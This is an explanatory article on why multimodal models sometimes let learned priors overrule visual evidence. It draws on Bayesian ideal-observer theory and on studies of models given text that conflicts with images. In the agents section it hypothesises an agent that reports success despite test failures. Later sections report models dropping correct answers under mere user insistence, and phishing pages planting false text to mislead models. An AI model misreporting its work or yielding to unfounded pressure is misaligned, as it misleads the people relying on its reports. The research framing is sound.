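# When learned priors overrule observed evidence in multimodal models and agents

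## Priors, evidence and how one can overrule the other

Some AI models that take both text and pictures as input answer "yellow" when shown a blue banana and asked its colour (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*). Nothing in the picture supports that answer. It comes from training, where text about bananas seldom suggests that they are any colour but yellow.

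A model's prior is the probability it gives an answer before taking the present evidence into account. A language prior is one that comes from patterns in text. Here, the evidence is the picture. The evidence usually outweighs the prior. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten models from the LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, InternVL2, BLIP-2 and DeepSeek-Janus families on 493 recoloured objects, and the colour in the picture outscored the usual colour in 58 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. It isn't obvious what kind of mistake the remaining 4 to 42% of cases are, or even that all of them are mistakes.

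### How a vision-language model arrives at a word

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that processes images, converted into vectors (lists of numbers), alongside words. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a VLM into an image encoder, a language model and a connector between them. The encoder typically cuts the picture into small squares, say 16 pixels on a side, and computes a vector for each. The connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture and the question as one sequence. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the picture's vectors enter this sequence just as word vectors do.

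The parts differ greatly in size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of open-weight models whose default encoder has about 400 million parameters and whose largest language model has 235 billion. The connector is a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one vector.

At the far end, the language model computes a score for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Vo writes the probability of a whole answer as a product:

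p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Each token depends on the tokens before it and on v, the vectors from the picture. For a one-word answer about a banana, the relative probability of "yellow" and "blue" depends on the difference between their scores. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1, so this difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, called the log-odds. Anyone with access to the scores can calculate it by subtraction.

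A language model brings strong expectations to this step because it was trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which requires learning such things as which colours go with which objects. Most of the model's usefulness comes from knowledge of this sort. Developers usually add images afterwards. The Qwen Team, for example, first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and the language model frozen. It then trained all the parts together on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed image and text data, before further training. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes some errors to an imbalance in which the language model is usually much larger and stronger than the vision model, and image–text data are far scarcer than text.

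Some newer models train on text and images together from the start, including Qwen3.5, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and Oxford, found that models which receive images late in training rely more on language priors. Mixing in images early should therefore reduce this reliance, but it probably won't eliminate it. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the usual method for such training, in which developers compute the training error only on text tokens. An image then shapes the model only where it helps predict a word. Since most bananas in pictures are yellow, the model can usually predict "yellow" correctly without using the image.

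Researchers can measure a language prior by asking a model the same question without the picture. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, using captions with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The text suggests volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. To score the strength of the prior, they divide the probability of the model's text-only guess by the sum of that probability and the probability of the correct word. A score of 0.99 therefore means that the guess is 99 times as probable as the correct word. They tested Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 (4B and 8B) on 2,839 items. In all five models, higher scores were associated with fewer correct completions when the picture was included. This is what one would expect if the prior caused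 the errors, but it doesn't show that it did.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Whether a prior *should* win is a question for probability theory. Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to revise a belief in the light of evidence, takes its simplest form with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under one answer than under another. Suppose a model's prior odds are 99 to 1 that a banana is yellow rather than blue, and it then receives a murky photograph that is 20 times more probable if the banana is blue. The Bayes factor is 20 in favour of blue, but the odds are still about 5 to 1 (99 divided by 20) that the banana is yellow, and a perfectly rational perceiver would reach the same answer.

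With a better photograph, one that favours blue by 1,000 to 1, blue wins at about 10 to 1.

On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, so pieces of evidence that are independent given the answer add up. Two crops of the same photograph are not independent, and adding them would count the same evidence twice. An input's evidence strength is how far it alone shifts the log-odds between two answers. In base 10, the prior of 99 to 1 contributes about 2.0 in favour of yellow, while the murky photograph contributes 1.3 in favour of blue and the better one 3.0.

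A real model need not add these numbers up correctly. It might multiply the evidence strength of an input by some factor before adding it in. Call that factor the evidence weight, β:

log-odds of the answer = prior log-odds + β × evidence strength

A model with a β of 1 is calibrated. At a β of 0.5, the better photograph contributes 1.5 instead of 3.0. Subtracting that from 2.0 leaves 0.5 in favour of yellow, or odds of about 3 to 1, so the model answers "yellow" even though the evidence should have led it to answer "blue". With these numbers, the model gives the wrong answer whenever β is below about two thirds.

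| Case | Prior for yellow | Evidence for blue | β | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murky picture | 99 to 1 (2.0) | 20 to 1 (1.3) | 1 | yellow, about 5 to 1 |
| Better picture | 99 to 1 (2.0) | 1,000 to 1 (3.0) | 1 | blue, about 10 to 1 |
| Better picture, half weight | 99 to 1 (2.0) | 1,000 to 1 (3.0) | 0.5 | yellow, about 3 to 1 |
| Better picture, stronger prior | 10,000 to 1 (4.0) | 1,000 to 1 (3.0) | 1 | yellow, about 10 to 1 |

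In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) fit a version of this equation to the answers of real VLMs, using one weight for the text and another for the image.

### Three routes to "yellow"

Three of the four rows in the table end in the same word, and they get there differently.

A very strong prior can outweigh good evidence even when the model has weighed that evidence correctly. This may not be an error. An ordinary banana photographed under blue light looks blue in the image, but it is still yellow, and a model that says so has used its prior well. The prior can also be overconfident. Someone who asks the colour of a banana is perhaps more likely than most people to be looking at an odd one, so prior odds of 10,000 to 1 may be too high. How much the prior should count also depends on the question. "What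 colour are most bananas?" should be answered from the prior even beside a picture of a blue one, and here models err by relying too much on the picture. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) found that LLaVA-Next-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B often followed the altered picture when asked about objects of that kind in general.

This defence is weaker for clear images. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a blue banana should provide evidence far stronger than 1,000 to 1, and only an absurdly strong prior could outweigh it. Researchers mostly use clear images, and for these the other two routes are the serious candidates.

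**Weak evidence** is one of them. The picture is clear, but the colour gets lost on the way: the encoder blurs it, or the connector passes on "banana" and drops "blue". What reaches the decision is then worth 20 to 1 when it should be worth 1,000 to 1, and the language model does the right thing with what it receives. This is an error of perception. (If the photograph itself is murky, there is no error anywhere, only a shortage of information.)

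**Underweighted evidence** is the remaining route. The model receives the colour information intact but gives it too little weight. This is the only route in which the model combines the prior and the evidence incorrectly, and it is what people usually mean when they complain that a model "ignores" the image.

Weak evidence and underweighted evidence need different fixes. A better encoder should help with weak evidence but may do nothing for underweighting. Increasing the image's influence should help with underweighting, but when the image is unclear, it will worsen a model that already weighs the evidence sensibly.

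A model's answer alone doesn't show whether the visual evidence was weak or the model gave it too little weight. An image worth 400 to 1 at half weight produces the same odds as an image worth 20 to 1 at full weight, because the square root of 400 is 20. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) gives a similar warning after finding that VLMs shown greyscale pictures seldom gave "gray" as the visible colour. It notes that a final answer can mix what is visible, what object the model recognises, what colour it expects and how it formats its output. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) infers from low scores on oddly coloured objects that low-level perception is probably not to blame. That may be correct, and colour is generally easy to perceive, which is a reason to suspect the prior, but establishing it would require measuring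 perception separately.

Separating perception from combination takes a second measurement. One option is to present each input alone, record how far it moves the log-odds, and then present the inputs together. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) did this with an image and a document that contradicted it, on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and a 0.5-billion-parameter LLaVA model. The fitted weight on the image was below 1 in every model, ranging from 0.586 to 0.895. The break-even point in the banana example, two thirds, falls inside that range, so the half-weight row of the table is somewhat pessimistic but not unrealistic.

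That method is unreliable for cases like the blue banana, where the model has only a picture and a prior. The weights describe how much of an image's influence survives when a document competes with it. If the model already underuses the image when there is no document, the measurement for the image alone will be low, and the image will look like weak evidence. The output doesn't show whether the evidence was weak or underused, so researchers have to look inside the network. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of their ten models, and these could identify the altered colour about equally well whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

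This is good evidence that the encoder represented the blue. It is weaker evidence for a combination error in the strict sense, because a classifier may detect information in a form that the model's later layers cannot use. The boundary between perception and combination is also partly a matter of definition.

### Hallucination, and models that act

A model's false statements about a picture are commonly called "hallucinations". For models that take images, Bai and colleagues define hallucination as generated text that does not match the visual content. They sort cases by whether the text is wrong about the objects present, their attributes, or the relations between them. In one example from their survey, a model calls a red banana yellow. This is an attribute error, which they trace to the language model's prior.

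But "hallucination" describes the result, whatever the cause, and many of the causes have little to do with learned facts such as bananas being yellow. Web captions are sometimes wrong about their pictures, and a model trained on them learns a poor match between images and text. Noise in an image can badly distort some of the encoder's vectors. In a long answer, the model's attention drifts from the picture towards the text it has already written. In another of the survey's examples, a model sees a kitchen with a refrigerator and reports a microwave because the two so often appear together in its training data. This does involve a prior, though not necessarily one from text. Models can also learn a prior over answers, and tend to say "yes" when asked whether something is present if their training contained few questions to which the answer was "no".

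A prior can also overrule the evidence without producing a hallucination. With the banana under blue light, for example, the prior gives the right answer. Other cases arise when the model is doing something besides describing a picture.

An agent is a model that takes actions in a loop and receives an observation after each one, such as a program's output, the text of a web page or a new camera frame. Suppose an agent edits a file, runs the tests and receives a report that two of them failed. Its prior may still favour "the tests pass", because it was trained on a lot of text in which people fix something and then announce that it is fixed. If the agent now reports success, the same three explanations apply as in the banana example. It may have had overwhelming reason to expect a pass, it may have missed the failure message in a long printout, or it may have registered the message but given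 it too little weight.

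## How an ideal observer weighs its cues

We can't say that a model gave its evidence too little weight unless we know how much weight the evidence should have had. Psychologists who study the senses calculate this with an ideal observer, a theoretical perceiver that combines its prior and its evidence by the rules of probability, and then check how closely real people match it. Most of their experiments concern quantities such as size or position, and they call each source of information about such a quantity a cue. Sight and touch, for example, are both cues to the height of a block.

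A second cue is useful even when the first is good. Ernst (2006) gives two reasons: it can replace the first cue when that cue fails, and an estimate based on both can be more reliable than an estimate based on either alone. The gain in reliability depends on how the observer combines them.

### Weighting by reliability

Suppose someone judges the height of a block to be 55 mm by sight and 51 mm by touch. Over many attempts, the visual estimates would scatter around the true height with a standard deviation (SD) of 2 mm, and the touch estimates with an SD of 4 mm. The plain average, 53 mm, has an SD of about 2.2 mm, so the person would do better to use sight alone than to average the two.

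A weighted average can beat both cues. Call the weight on sight w, which leaves 1 − w for touch. If the errors of the two senses are independent, the variance of the average (the square of its SD) is

σ² = w²σ_V² + (1 − w)²σ_T²

where σ_V and σ_T are the SDs for vision and touch. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

w = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²)

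The inverse of a cue's variance is its reliability, so the best weight for a cue is its share of the total reliability. Putting this w back into the first equation gives

1/σ² = 1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²

In other words, reliabilities add. Both are positive, so the combined variance is always below that of either cue.

For the block, the reliabilities are 1/4 and 1/16, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The estimate is 54.2 mm, with an SD of about 1.8 mm, only 11% lower than with sight alone. The gain is largest when the cues are equally reliable, but even then the SD falls by just 29% (a factor of √2), so experimenters testing for the gain are trying to detect a small effect.

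Landy, Banks and Knill show in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* that Bayes' rule leads to the same formula when the noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve. A Gaussian prior then enters the average like one more cue. Suppose the person knows that blocks of this kind are usually about 50 mm high, with an SD of 3 mm. The prior's reliability is 1/9, and the estimate drops to 53.1 mm. Now suppose the person's vision is blurred until its SD is 8 mm, while the two readings stay the same.

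| Vision | Weight on sight | Weight on touch | Weight on prior | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (SD 2 mm) | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 53.1 mm |
| Blurred (SD 8 mm) | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 50.7 mm |

The prior is as strong as it was before, but its weight has more than doubled because the observed evidence has become less reliable. An observer whose estimate ends up close to the usual height under these conditions has still weighed the cues correctly.

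The rule holds only if the cues are unbiased. If touch always reads 3 mm low, the average includes part of that error and the weights above are no longer the best ones. The noise in the two cues must also be independent. Landy and colleagues note that for correlated Gaussian noise the best estimate is still a weighted average, but the weights must account for the correlation. If the errors of sight and touch in the block example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on touch would be zero. Both cues must also be about the same thing, and much of the later research concerns what an observer should do when they may not be.

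### From capture to combination

Psychologists used to think that when two senses disagreed, people perceived what one of them reported and ignored the other. *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size* (Hershberger and Misceo, 1996) describes a 1964 experiment by Rock and Victor in which people held a 25 mm plastic square through a silk cloth while looking at it through a lens that made it look about 16 mm wide. They noticed nothing odd. When they later picked out a matching square by touch alone, they chose one of 16.2 mm on average, so vision appeared to have "captured" touch.

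The weighting rule offers another explanation: vision dominates when it is much more reliable than touch. If so, making vision less reliable should make touch dominate. Two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in 2002 by asking four observers to judge the height of a virtual bar about 55 mm tall. Observers saw the bar as a pattern of dots through stereo glasses and felt it through force-feedback devices on the thumb and index finger. The researchers degraded vision by shifting the dots to random depths.

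They first measured how large a difference in height people could reliably detect with each sense alone. The threshold was about 8.5% of the bar's height for touch, 4% for vision with clean dots, and 20% for vision with the noisiest dots. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so these figures predict a weight on vision of about 0.82 in the clean condition and 0.15 in the noisiest.

Observers then saw and felt the bars at the same time. In one bar of each pair, the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm, though none of the observers noticed. The other bar's seen and felt heights were the same, and the experimenters found the height at which it seemed as tall as the first. A match at the seen height would mean a weight of 1 on vision, and a match at the felt height a weight of 0. The measured weight on vision fell as noise increased, much as predicted. Because the noise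 level varied at random from one trial to the next, people must have set their weights during the one second that each bar appeared.

Correct weights alone don't prove that people combined the cues. In the block example, someone who relied on sight in 80% of trials and on touch in the other 20% would also average 54.2 mm. But their answers would have an SD of about 3 mm, which is worse than sight alone, whereas combining the cues gives an SD of 1.8 mm. The Berkeley observers' thresholds with both senses together were also close to the predicted ones, as expected if they had combined the cues.

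Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, applied the same reasoning to the illusion that a voice comes from a puppet's mouth. They showed people blurry blobs of light and played clicks, and asked which of two presentations was further to the left. People could locate the smallest blobs to within about 1°, the clicks to within about 6°, and the largest blobs to within about 20°. When a blob and a click came from slightly different places, people heard the click as closer to the blob if the blob was small. With medium-sized blobs, they perceived the event about halfway between the two. With the largest blobs the illusion reversed, and they located the event near the click.

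Precision improved as well. In six observers, tested with blobs about as easy to locate as the clicks, thresholds with both cues were better than the average of the single-cue thresholds by a factor of 1.425, close to the predicted 1.414. The individual results were noisier than this agreement suggests, since only two of the six did significantly better with both cues than with their better single cue.

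### When the cues should stay apart

A weighted average of cues makes sense only if the cues measure the same thing. If a flash comes from the left and a bang from far to the right, averaging their locations gives a point in the middle, where probably nothing happened. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) point out that the earlier studies that found near-optimal combination of sight and touch used signals that came from the same place.

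Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, extended the ideal observer so that it also works out whether the cues share a cause. It starts with a prior probability that they do and updates it by Bayes' rule:

odds of one cause = prior odds of one cause × p(cues | one cause) / p(cues | two causes)

A large discrepancy is improbable under one cause, because it would require an unusually large sensory error, so it pushes the odds towards two causes. Writing P for the resulting probability of one cause, the observer's estimate of the sound's position is

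estimate = P × (merged estimate) + (1 − P) × (estimate from sound alone)

The influence of the light therefore fades as the discrepancy grows. No fixed pair of weights can reproduce this.

Körding and colleagues fitted the model to 19 people who reported the positions of a flash and a burst of noise, each at one of five places between 10° left and 10° right. With four parameters, it explained 97% of the variance in their answers, while a model that always merges the cues explained 56%. The average SD was 2.1° for vision and 9.2° for hearing. The participants also had a mild prior for positions near the centre, with an SD of 12.3°, and their average prior probability of a common cause was only 0.28.

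Suppose the flash seems to be 10° to the right and the noise 10° to the left. The probability of a common cause is then about 8%. From the sound alone, the observer would place the noise 6.4° to the left, since the prior pulls the estimate towards the centre. An observer forced to merge the cues would place it 8.7° to the *right*. Averaging these two estimates, weighted by the probability of separate causes and of a common cause, gives 5.2° to the left, so the flash shifts the estimate by only 1.2°.

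Other experiments also show that one sense influences another less as their signals grow further apart. In *Resolving multisensory conflict*, Roach, Heron and McGraw (2006) asked people to judge the rate of a visual or auditory signal while ignoring a conflicting rate in the other sense. As the two rates diverged, people shifted gradually from partially merging them to separating them completely. The review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026) reports the same gradual pattern for judgements of location.

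Causal inference may also explain why Rock and Victor's result proved fragile. Hershberger and Misceo ran a modified version of their experiment with 72 students, again using a lens that halved the visual size. Students who chose a match by eye mostly followed what they had seen, and students who chose by hand mostly followed what they had felt, even when they didn't know in advance which kind of match they would make. If they had merged the two sizes, they would have given roughly the same answer either way. A discrepancy of a factor of two is far beyond the 11% maximum in the Berkeley experiment, so it isn't surprising that they kept them separate.

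In an experiment that Körding and colleagues reanalysed, people also said whether they perceived one source or two. When they perceived two, they placed the sound, on average, slightly farther from the light than it really was. The causal inference model does this too, although nothing in it pushes the two estimates apart. People report two sources mainly on trials where random error has already made the sound seem far from the light, so selecting those trials also selects errors in that direction. Sorting a model's answers by outcome before measuring the influence of its inputs could introduce the same bias.

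### Choosing between categories

Questions put to a VLM usually have categorical answers, such as "blue" or "yellow". For these, the ideal observer adds log Bayes factors to the prior log-odds, as in the banana example.

Suppose blocks come in only two heights, 54 mm and 50 mm, and the short ones are five times as common. For Gaussian noise, a reading of x contributes

log Bayes factor = (difference between the heights) × (x − midpoint) / σ²

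in natural logarithms. Sight, at 55 mm with an SD of 2 mm, contributes 4 × 3 / 4 = 3.0 in favour of the tall block. Touch, at 51 mm with an SD of 4 mm, contributes 0.25 in favour of the short one, and the prior contributes another 1.6 (the logarithm of 5). The sum favours the tall block by 1.1, or about 3 to 1. With blurred vision, the contribution of sight shrinks from 3.0 to 0.19, and the short block wins at about 5 to 1.

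The word "weight" now has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In an average, the weight on sight should fall when vision gets blurry. On the log-odds scale, the evidence strength already includes the variance, so it shrinks as vision blurs. The observer multiplies that strength by the evidence weight β, which should stay at 1 whether vision is clear or blurred.

β departs from 1 when the observer is wrong about its own noise. It equals the true variance divided by the variance that the observer assumes. Someone who treats blurred vision with an SD of 8 mm as though its SD were 2 mm has a β of 16. Someone who takes an SD of 2 mm for 2.8 mm has a β of about 0.5, like the model in the previous section that gave a good photograph half its proper weight.

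Categories add another source of variance because their members differ from each other. Bejjanki, Clayards and colleagues (2011), in *Cue Integration in Categorical Tasks*, studied this with the syllables "ba" and "da", which different speakers (and the same speaker at different times) pronounce differently. Even a perfectly sharp view of someone's lips leaves some doubt about the syllable, so the relevant variance is the sensory noise plus the natural variation within the category. If natural variation contributes 9 units and sensory noise 1, quadrupling the sensory noise raises the total only from 10 to 13.

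Bejjanki and colleagues therefore expected blur to reduce people's reliance on the lips, but by less than sensory noise alone would predict. Eight people behaved this way, over 4,628 trials each with a synthetic face and voice. The result fits the theory, but the theory is flexible enough to fit effects of other sizes too. Because the experimenters didn't measure how much real speakers vary, they could test the direction of the effect but not its exact size. Performance with the face alone was also a poor guide to how noisy vision was when people saw and heard the syllable together. This is a problem for any method that measures inputs one at a time and assumes they behave the same way in combination.

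### Where people depart from the ideal

People don't always match the prediction. In *Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization*, Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin (2003) had ten people locate a bump in a field of dots together with a burst of noise 3° away. As the experimenters scattered more of the dots, the average weight on vision fell from about 0.8 to about 0.5. A fall was predicted, but the weight was above the ideal at every level of visual noise. Battaglia and colleagues could explain this by adding a prior belief that vision has little noise. In the terms used here, these observers had a β above 1 for vision.

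Alais and Burr, who had found no such excess, suspected the procedure used by Battaglia and colleagues. The visual signal was always to the left of the sound, so people could have gradually recalibrated one sense to the other. Battaglia and colleagues also did not measure whether precision improved when both cues were present.

*Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* (Arnold, Petrie and colleagues, 2019), a later experiment, did measure precision, and the result was worse for the theory. The experiment adjusted the difficulty for each of 20 people so that sight and sound were about equally useful for judging location. People were right in 69% of trials with both cues and 67% with their better single cue, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the cues conflicted, people sided with vision more often than with sound, although vision was no more accurate. The results were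 closer to probability summation, though that didn't fit well either. In this simpler account, each sense has an independent chance of producing the right answer, and the brain never estimates how noisy either one is.

Reliability weighting and probability summation are hard to tell apart because they predict similar accuracy. Arnold and colleagues calculate that if each cue alone gives 75% correct answers, reliability weighting predicts about 83% for the two cues together and probability summation about 80%.

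Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, argue that much of the literature has used the wrong comparison to test whether people combine cues. Suppose half of a group has an SD of 1 for sight and 3 for hearing, and the other half has the reverse. The group average is then 2 for each sense. If everyone uses only their better sense when both cues are available, the average falls to 1, which looks like a large gain from combination even though nobody has combined anything. The remedy is to compare each person's performance with both cues to their performance with their better cue alone.

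Of the 45 studies Scheller and Nardini examined, 80% used the group-average comparison. In their simulations, this method could produce false positives up to 100% of the time. They add that agreement with the optimum proves little by itself. If two cues have SDs of 1 and 3, the ideal observer's combined estimate has an SD of 0.95, which is hard to distinguish in practice from the SD of 1.0 for someone who ignores the worse cue.

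This weakens many claims of optimal combination, though not all. Alais and Burr did compare each observer with that observer's better cue, and the group difference was significant. But six observers, some of whom knew the purpose of the experiment, are weak evidence for a general law. In *Internal biases are linked to disrupted cue combination in children and adults*, Negen, Slater and colleagues (2022) list several similar experiments that failed to find the gain. They suggest that the assumption of unbiased cues is at fault. If a sound straight ahead seems to be 2° to the right, and a light in the same place seems to be 1° to the left, the perceiver has some reason to treat them as separate events.

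Negen and colleagues found some support for this. Most studies find no cue combination at ages 7 to 10, but among 95 children of that age, those whose two cues to the slant of a surface agreed better also gained more from having both. Adults combined sight and sound more after an intervention designed to reduce the mismatch between them. Negen and colleagues call the evidence strong but preliminary. It fits the view of Alais and Burr (2019) that the weighting rule is an excellent model once the senses are calibrated to each other.

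People can also depart from an ideal observer by benefiting from visual cues that wouldn't help an ideal observer doing causal inference. In *Task-uninformative visual stimuli improve auditory spatial discrimination in humans* (Cappelloni, Shivkumar and colleagues, 2019), listeners heard a tone on one side and noise on the other, and had to say which side the tone was on. They were about 2 percentage points more accurate when shapes appeared on the screen at the positions of the sounds than when the shapes appeared in the centre, although the shapes gave no clue about which sound was which. Perhaps the shapes anchor the perceived positions of the sounds and so correct errors that an ideal observer wouldn't make.

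Landy and colleagues defend the ideal observer even for cases like this. They argue that when people depart from the optimum, the experimenter has often misdescribed the task or the information available, and that looking for the mismatch is informative. This is reasonable up to a point, but a theory becomes hard to refute if researchers add a new prior or source of variance after every failure. The evidence that people generally rely less on a cue as it gets noisier is much better than the evidence that they reach the exact optimum.

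### The same tests on a machine

Experimenters can replace the human observer with a VLM, as Barua, Mahowald and Rudman did when they fitted an observer model to VLMs' answers. A VLM is in some ways an easier subject, because it doesn't tire and researchers with access to its output scores can read the log-odds directly instead of inferring them from hundreds of choices.

The most basic test is to degrade one input in steps. As an image gets noisier, a competing text or the prior should count for more in the answer. A model that gives a sharp picture and a ruined one the same influence is not weighing by reliability. The size of the change matters too, and researchers can judge it against the optimum by calculating, from the model's performance on each input alone, how well it ought to do with both. They should make this comparison separately for each model, since averaging over models that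 are good at different inputs would recreate the false gains that Scheller and Nardini describe.

Reliability has to be measured by how often the model is wrong, not by how confident it is. If a model is equally overconfident about blurry images with or without accompanying text, its log-odds with both inputs will still be the sum of its log-odds for each, and a β fitted to those numbers will be 1. The model would combine its inputs correctly but trust the image too much, and only a comparison with its error rate would reveal this.

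Researchers must also measure the prior separately. The log-odds from an image-only run and a text-only run each include the prior, so adding them counts it twice, and one copy must be subtracted. This correction was mostly unnecessary in the experiments on human senses, because their blocks and flashes gave people little reason to expect one answer over another, but with familiar objects the prior can be the largest term in the sum.

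Two inputs also conflict only if they plausibly have a common cause. If a document describes a red car and the picture shows a green one, the document may be about another car. A model could then be right to disregard one input, as long as the question is about the other.

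## How vision-language models weigh a text against an image

Researchers often study how a VLM combines its inputs by giving it a passage of text that contradicts a picture. The model might receive a photograph of a clear blue sky, a passage describing the sky as overcast and grey, and the question "What color is the sky?" Researchers then count how often its answer matches the picture and how often it matches the text. Groups that ran this kind of test in 2025 and 2026 reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile, at least at first.

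### Conflicting reports

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported that VLMs have a "blind faith in text". They gave ten models questions about photographs, documents, maths problems and web pages, together with true, false or irrelevant text, and warned the models that the text might contain errors. For questions where a model's answer from the image alone differed from its answer from the text alone, they recorded which of the two it chose when it had both.

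When everyday photographs were paired with false descriptions, LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose the text's answer over the image's 86% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 29%. Claude Haiku chose the text's answer 83% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 27% of the time and Claude Sonnet 10%.

A model should follow the text when the description is true and the model has misread the picture, so a high rate of following the text isn't necessarily a fault. But LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed true and false descriptions equally often, which suggests that its reading of the picture did little to help it tell them apart. Phi-3.5 also followed the text more when it came before the picture, whereas an ideal observer would give the same answer in either order.

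Phishing sites show the practical risk, because their owners can write a false brand name into a page's code. When Deng and colleagues gave models such pages along with screenshots, Molmo-7B-D's accuracy at naming the brand fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's didn't fall.

Other groups found models that lean towards the image. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), models had to report the content of either a caption or a picture when the two contradicted each other. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when reporting the caption than when reporting the picture.

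One model's preference can also change from task to task. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) tested Qwen2-VL (7B and 72B), Llama 3.2 90B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on five tasks. They subtracted the percentage of answers that followed the text from the percentage that followed the image. The difference ranged from +57 points for GPT-4o mini finding the roots of polynomials to −74 for Qwen2-VL-72B judging where objects were in a scene. Models generally relied more on the image as problems got harder. For example, when asked whether two points in a network were connected, most relied entirely on the drawing once the network had 32 or more links.

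The polynomial task suggests why. Each formula came with a plot that marked the roots in red. A linear equation is easy to solve from the formula, but for higher degrees it is much easier to read the roots off the plot. GPT-4o mini found the roots 39% of the time from the formula alone and 97% of the time from the plot alone, so it made sense for the model to rely more on the plot.

Differences in accuracy don't fully explain why a model favours text over an image. GPT-4o classified functions as convex or not about equally well from their formulas (94%) and their plots (93%), but when the two conflicted, it favoured the formula by 65 percentage points.

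In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested misleading text in a conversation. They started with 920 questions that all eleven models had answered correctly, and followed each with a message arguing for a wrong answer. After a single message, average accuracy fell to 52%, ranging from 16% for GPT-4o mini to 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote the messages and may have benefited from that. The models had to answer without an extended reasoning step.

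Some of this looks more like deference than a judgement about evidence. GPT-4o kept its correct answer 80% of the time against a reasoned argument but only 26% of the time when the user simply insisted, even though insistence adds no information about the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the opposite pattern, keeping 82% of its correct answers against insistence and 43% against argument. Zhang, Ding and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may make proprietary models vulnerable to repeated claims. A system prompt telling four proprietary models to check the image carefully raised their average accuracy by only 4 to 9 points.

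Newer models still struggle with conflicting inputs. *C³PO* (2026), a benchmark that combines video, audio, images and text, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far below humans and that the performance of smaller open models often collapsed when their inputs openly conflicted.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *When Modalities Conflict* that the results are mixed because models follow whichever input leaves them less uncertain. They drew coloured shapes and varied the difficulty of the picture and the text separately. A hard picture had clutter around a small, partly hidden shape. An easy text named the colour, while a hard one described the square as the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings. They measured a model's uncertainty when it had only the picture or only the text, using entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one word and rises as the probability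 spreads out.

All six LLaVA and Qwen models tested became steadily less likely to follow the text as it became more uncertain relative to the image. The Qwen models were equally likely to follow either one only when the text was clearly less uncertain than the image, so they had an underlying preference for vision. The LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards text.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues took uncertainty into account to separate a model's preference for text or images from its skill at reading them. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often overall than Qwen2.5-VL did, but mostly because it found the test images easier. After the adjustment, Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images.

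Their curves don't show how a model reaches its decision. A curve could fall because the model always follows whichever input it is surer of, or because it adds up the evidence from both.

### Two weights from Bayes' rule

To tell such rules apart, Barua and colleagues worked out how an ideal observer would combine a passage and a picture that disagree, then allowed for one kind of departure from the ideal.

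Call the answer that the text supports a_T and the answer that the image supports a_V. The quantity to explain is the model's log-odds between them when it has both the text t and the image v:

s = log [ p(a_T | t, v) / p(a_V | t, v) ]

A positive s means that the model prefers the text's answer. The question is part of the input throughout, and the formulas leave it out for brevity. By Bayes' rule,

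s = log [ p(t, v | a_T) / p(t, v | a_V) ] + π₀

where π₀ = log [ p(a_T) / p(a_V) ] is the prior log-odds.

The first term still involves the text and the image together. Barua and colleagues split it by assuming that the two are independent given the answer, so that p(t, v | a) = p(t | a) × p(v | a). If the sky is in fact blue, for example, then the details of the photograph carry no further information about what the passage will say. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

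s = π₀ + e_T + e_V

Here e_T = log [ p(t | a_T) / p(t | a_V) ] is the evidence strength of the text, and e_V is the same quantity for the image. A positive value means the evidence supports the text's answer, so e_V is normally negative.

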